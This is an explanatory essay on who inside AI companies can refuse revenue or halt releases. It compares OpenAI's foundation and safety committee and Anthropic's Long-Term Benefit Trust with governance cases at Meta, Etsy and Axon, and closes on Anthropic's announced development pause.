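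Sales had been flat for only two months when the memo came, which is a short time to see whether revenue pressure changes policy. A later change may also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI said in February that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured, and it still promises in its policy to allow more categories over time. If it accepts gambling advertisements in 2027, it could cite that plan, and the date alone would not show whether flat revenue had sped up the decision.

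## Who inside an AI company can refuse revenue

In December 2026, OpenAI's president told staff to consider revenue before starting a project. A chief executive at any AI developer could give the same order, and staff would need someone with the power to overrule it if a release or a customer looked dangerous. At a few companies, a committee, a trust or a founder has some of that power.

| Who | Who chooses them | Can they stop a release? | Can they refuse a customer? | Can they block a weaker safety policy? |
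|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, at Meta | His own votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes | No clear power | Yes, by requiring stricter measures |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | In one situation | Only by changing directors | Only by changing directors |
| Axon's AI ethics board, until 2022 | Axon | No | No | No |

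Apart from Zuckerberg, nobody in the table has a direct say over customers. Managers still decide whether to accept a new kind of advertiser or sign a military contract.

### A legal duty with few enforcers

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's purpose, as stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

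Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who want to turn money down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale to Elon Musk as an example in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him unfit to run the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

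Public benefit corporation status does much more to let directors refuse revenue than to make them refuse it. Delaware law accepts almost any balance between profit and purpose that informed and disinterested directors strike. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so people harmed by the company's products cannot. Anthropic considered the status inadequate and wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

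### Etsy's certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, lost a weaker form of the same commitment in 2017. It had a B Corp certificate from B Lab, a non-profit organisation that grades companies on how they treat workers, communities and the environment. To keep the certificate, Etsy had to become a public benefit corporation by the end of that year.

Etsy went public in 2015, and by early 2017 its shares were trading well below the offer price. Revenue was growing 18% a year, but the company had slipped into a small loss. That spring a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares publicly demanded lower costs and a possible sale, and two larger investment firms bought stakes. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and over the next two months Etsy announced cuts of more than a fifth of its staff. In November Silverman said that Etsy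 would let its B Corp certification lapse, because keeping it required a change of legal form that would be complicated and that no listed company had tested.

He had a point, since Delaware then required the approval of two-thirds of the shares. Delaware eased this requirement in 2020, and the software company Veeva made the change in 2021 while it was publicly listed. But Etsy's investors had bought shares in an ordinary company, and they could replace the people who cared about the certificate. B Lab could withdraw the certificate but had no other power over the company.

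The certificate had not stopped Etsy from loosening its rules on sellers either. In October 2013, while certified and growing fast, Etsy began letting sellers use outside manufacturers for goods it still called handmade.

### Advisers who could only resign

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so.

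In the spring of 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. He had not waited for the board's view on this much broader plan. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Smith paused the project just before they published their resignation letter.

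Axon's revenue had grown by 27% the year before, so it was not short of money. Smith presented the drones as a response to the shooting, and he may well have meant it. The board's members influenced him through the publicity they could create by leaving, but they could leave only once. Axon replaced the board with another advisory council. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, and the former board's chairman, Barry Friedman, objected from outside the company.

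OpenAI's advisers on well-being were in the same position. They unanimously opposed its adult mode, but OpenAI continued with the plan until investors objected too.

### A founder with most of the votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can appoint and remove every director, so activist investors could not force him out as they did Dickerson, and he could give up revenue for years. In 2022, when Meta's sales were falling and shareholders were urging him to spend less on virtual reality, he kept spending billions on it.

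He did not use the same freedom to remove fraudulent advertisers. Meta denies that he ordered the company to close the team that had halved banned advertising from China, but no one could have stopped him from keeping it.

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts but can only advise on its rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not shown that it had studied their effect on human rights.

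### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's directors have used the strongest power any board has, and it did not last a week. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An outside review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not a concern about safety, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

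In 2018, Google staff helped end a military contract by threatening to leave, while at OpenAI the same threat protected the chief executive. Many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares at a high valuation and stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart, though many also believed the board had behaved badly.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so it made them 20 commitments. Those made to California are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

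Under these undertakings, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, calls this rule the most important concession. How much the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that can find security flaws clearly counts, but accepting gambling advertisements probably does not, so directors can still weigh revenue in most decisions about which customers to accept.

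The foundation is supposed to oversee the company, but at first their boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the safety committee. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, pointed this out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. A foundation director who voted to halt a release would therefore have to answer for the lost sales as a director of the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

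Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

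Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on whether a model is safe to release, after hearing from an internal advisory group. The committee can then intervene, but there is no public record that it has ever overruled him. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but management could have made that decision alone. A year earlier, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

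The attorneys general of Delaware and California may matter more than the committee. They do not own shares or sit on either board. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance, and both states have reserved the right to go to court.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company's shares. They hold one special share, which has no claim on profits but lets them elect directors. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to a majority over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The directors they have elected include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. Since February 2026 they have had the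 right to elect four of seven directors.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

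The listing on 19 November 2026 left the trust with four of the seven board seats, but it cannot fill one of them alone. The trust nominates the seventh director, and the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment and removal. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control this committee. The trust therefore chooses three directors freely, the founders in effect choose three, and both sides must accept the seventh, who would break a tie. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust does not have a guaranteed majority.

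The founders gained their power just before the listing, when Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold shares without ordinary votes, as do the seven suppliers and investors that bought shares alongside the public.

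This makes Anthropic much harder to attack than Etsy was. A hedge fund cannot replace Dario Amodei, and a large customer such as Amazon cannot vote for looser rules. Zinner notes that suppliers still have influence through their financing contracts, but there is no evidence that they have used it to press Anthropic.

The listing also affected who can overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier essay, described a clause that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. Employees have a separate class of shares that votes only on a few matters. Giving founders and employees this power is safer than leaving it with outside investors if the danger is a hostile shareholder, but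 not if the danger is that the company's own people want the revenue. In 2023, OpenAI's employees quickly sided with their chief executive.

Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to defend the trust in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an outside investor or group can sue to enforce the trust's terms only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. At the company's value on its first day of trading, that stake would be worth around $100 billion. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also sue.

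### Safety policies that mention competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for assessing and responding to dangerous abilities in its models, also gives the trust a veto that does not depend on directors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. But if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risks other developers' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve.

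That argument entered the companies' safety policies in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, leaving it to its use policies and other rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly dropped a commitment to test customised versions of its models. In September 2025 Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers.

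Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Its old policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The new version replaced this with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic promised to delay development only if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead.

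Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the regular reports, but worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow too gradually for any single moment to cause alarm.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company, but if several companies adopt it, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest, because each can point to the risk that another has already created. The old promise was valuable because it applied when keeping it was expensive. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when it made the change, so the pressure came from competitors, not a shortage of money. Requiring the trust's approval for this argument addresses part of the problem well, but it is unknown whether the trustees have ever refused it.

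Some of these policies now have legal force. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although they write it themselves and can revise it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI denied the accusation and pointed to unclear wording in the framework. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

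### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its duties may cost shareholders money. Directors must balance profit against the company's purpose, and safety assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general release. Holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so an investor who disagrees can only sell. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or drop purchases.

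Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, thought Anthropic had understated its willingness to make sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal business. He thought Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. If investors bought shares on that basis, a company that slowed down alone would be giving up something they paid for.

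### The pause

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally slowed down a little. He wrote that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued.

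These steps go further than Mowshowitz expected from the prospectus. Amodei argues that careful practices spread because staff and customers reward them, so a company can push its rivals to adopt them by going first. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue "at many points" for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

Anthropic could afford the delay. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Sharma suggests that boards check whether they could pay for a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, so 90 days of those payments would be roughly $17 billion, or 7% of its cash including the share sales. It could also keep selling the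 models it had already released. A company in NSO's position in 2021, borrowing to pay its staff, could not have afforded such a delay. Anthropic might not be able to either if its sales fell for a year while those bills continued.

Amodei presented the steps as the company's voluntary choice, not as an order from the trust or the directors. He probably had the board's support, since such a delay affects the whole business, but he is also a director, one of the seven founders who control the general vote, and one of the two officials who decide under the scaling policy whether a model is safe enough. A restraint on the chief executive is tested only when he wants to go ahead and someone stops him. That happened at NSO, where the fund's managers refused sales that Shalev Hulio wanted, but there is no public sign that it has happened at Anthropic.

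The structure may still have helped Amodei slow down. At Etsy, a chief executive who put other aims above profit lost his job within months of activist investors arriving. Amodei knew that outside shareholders could not remove him, and that his duty as a director allowed him to weigh safety against their financial interests. But the same votes would protect him, or a less cautious successor, from shareholders who wanted more safety. If the founders chose revenue, the trust would have to act through directors, and Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust might be unable to remove a majority of them.

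The trustees could also be influencing decisions in private. A chief executive who expects them to object may never propose something they would reject. That kind of veto leaves no record, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from a trust that has never had any influence. Anthropic could settle some of the doubt by publishing how often the trustees have had to approve a risk report and whether they have sent one back.

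In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, arguing that AI companies should not police themselves. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei partly agrees, since he calls in his November essay for laws that would require outside tests and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Until such laws exist, Anthropic can end the pause when it judges its filters good enough, and its policy normally leaves that judgement to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer.
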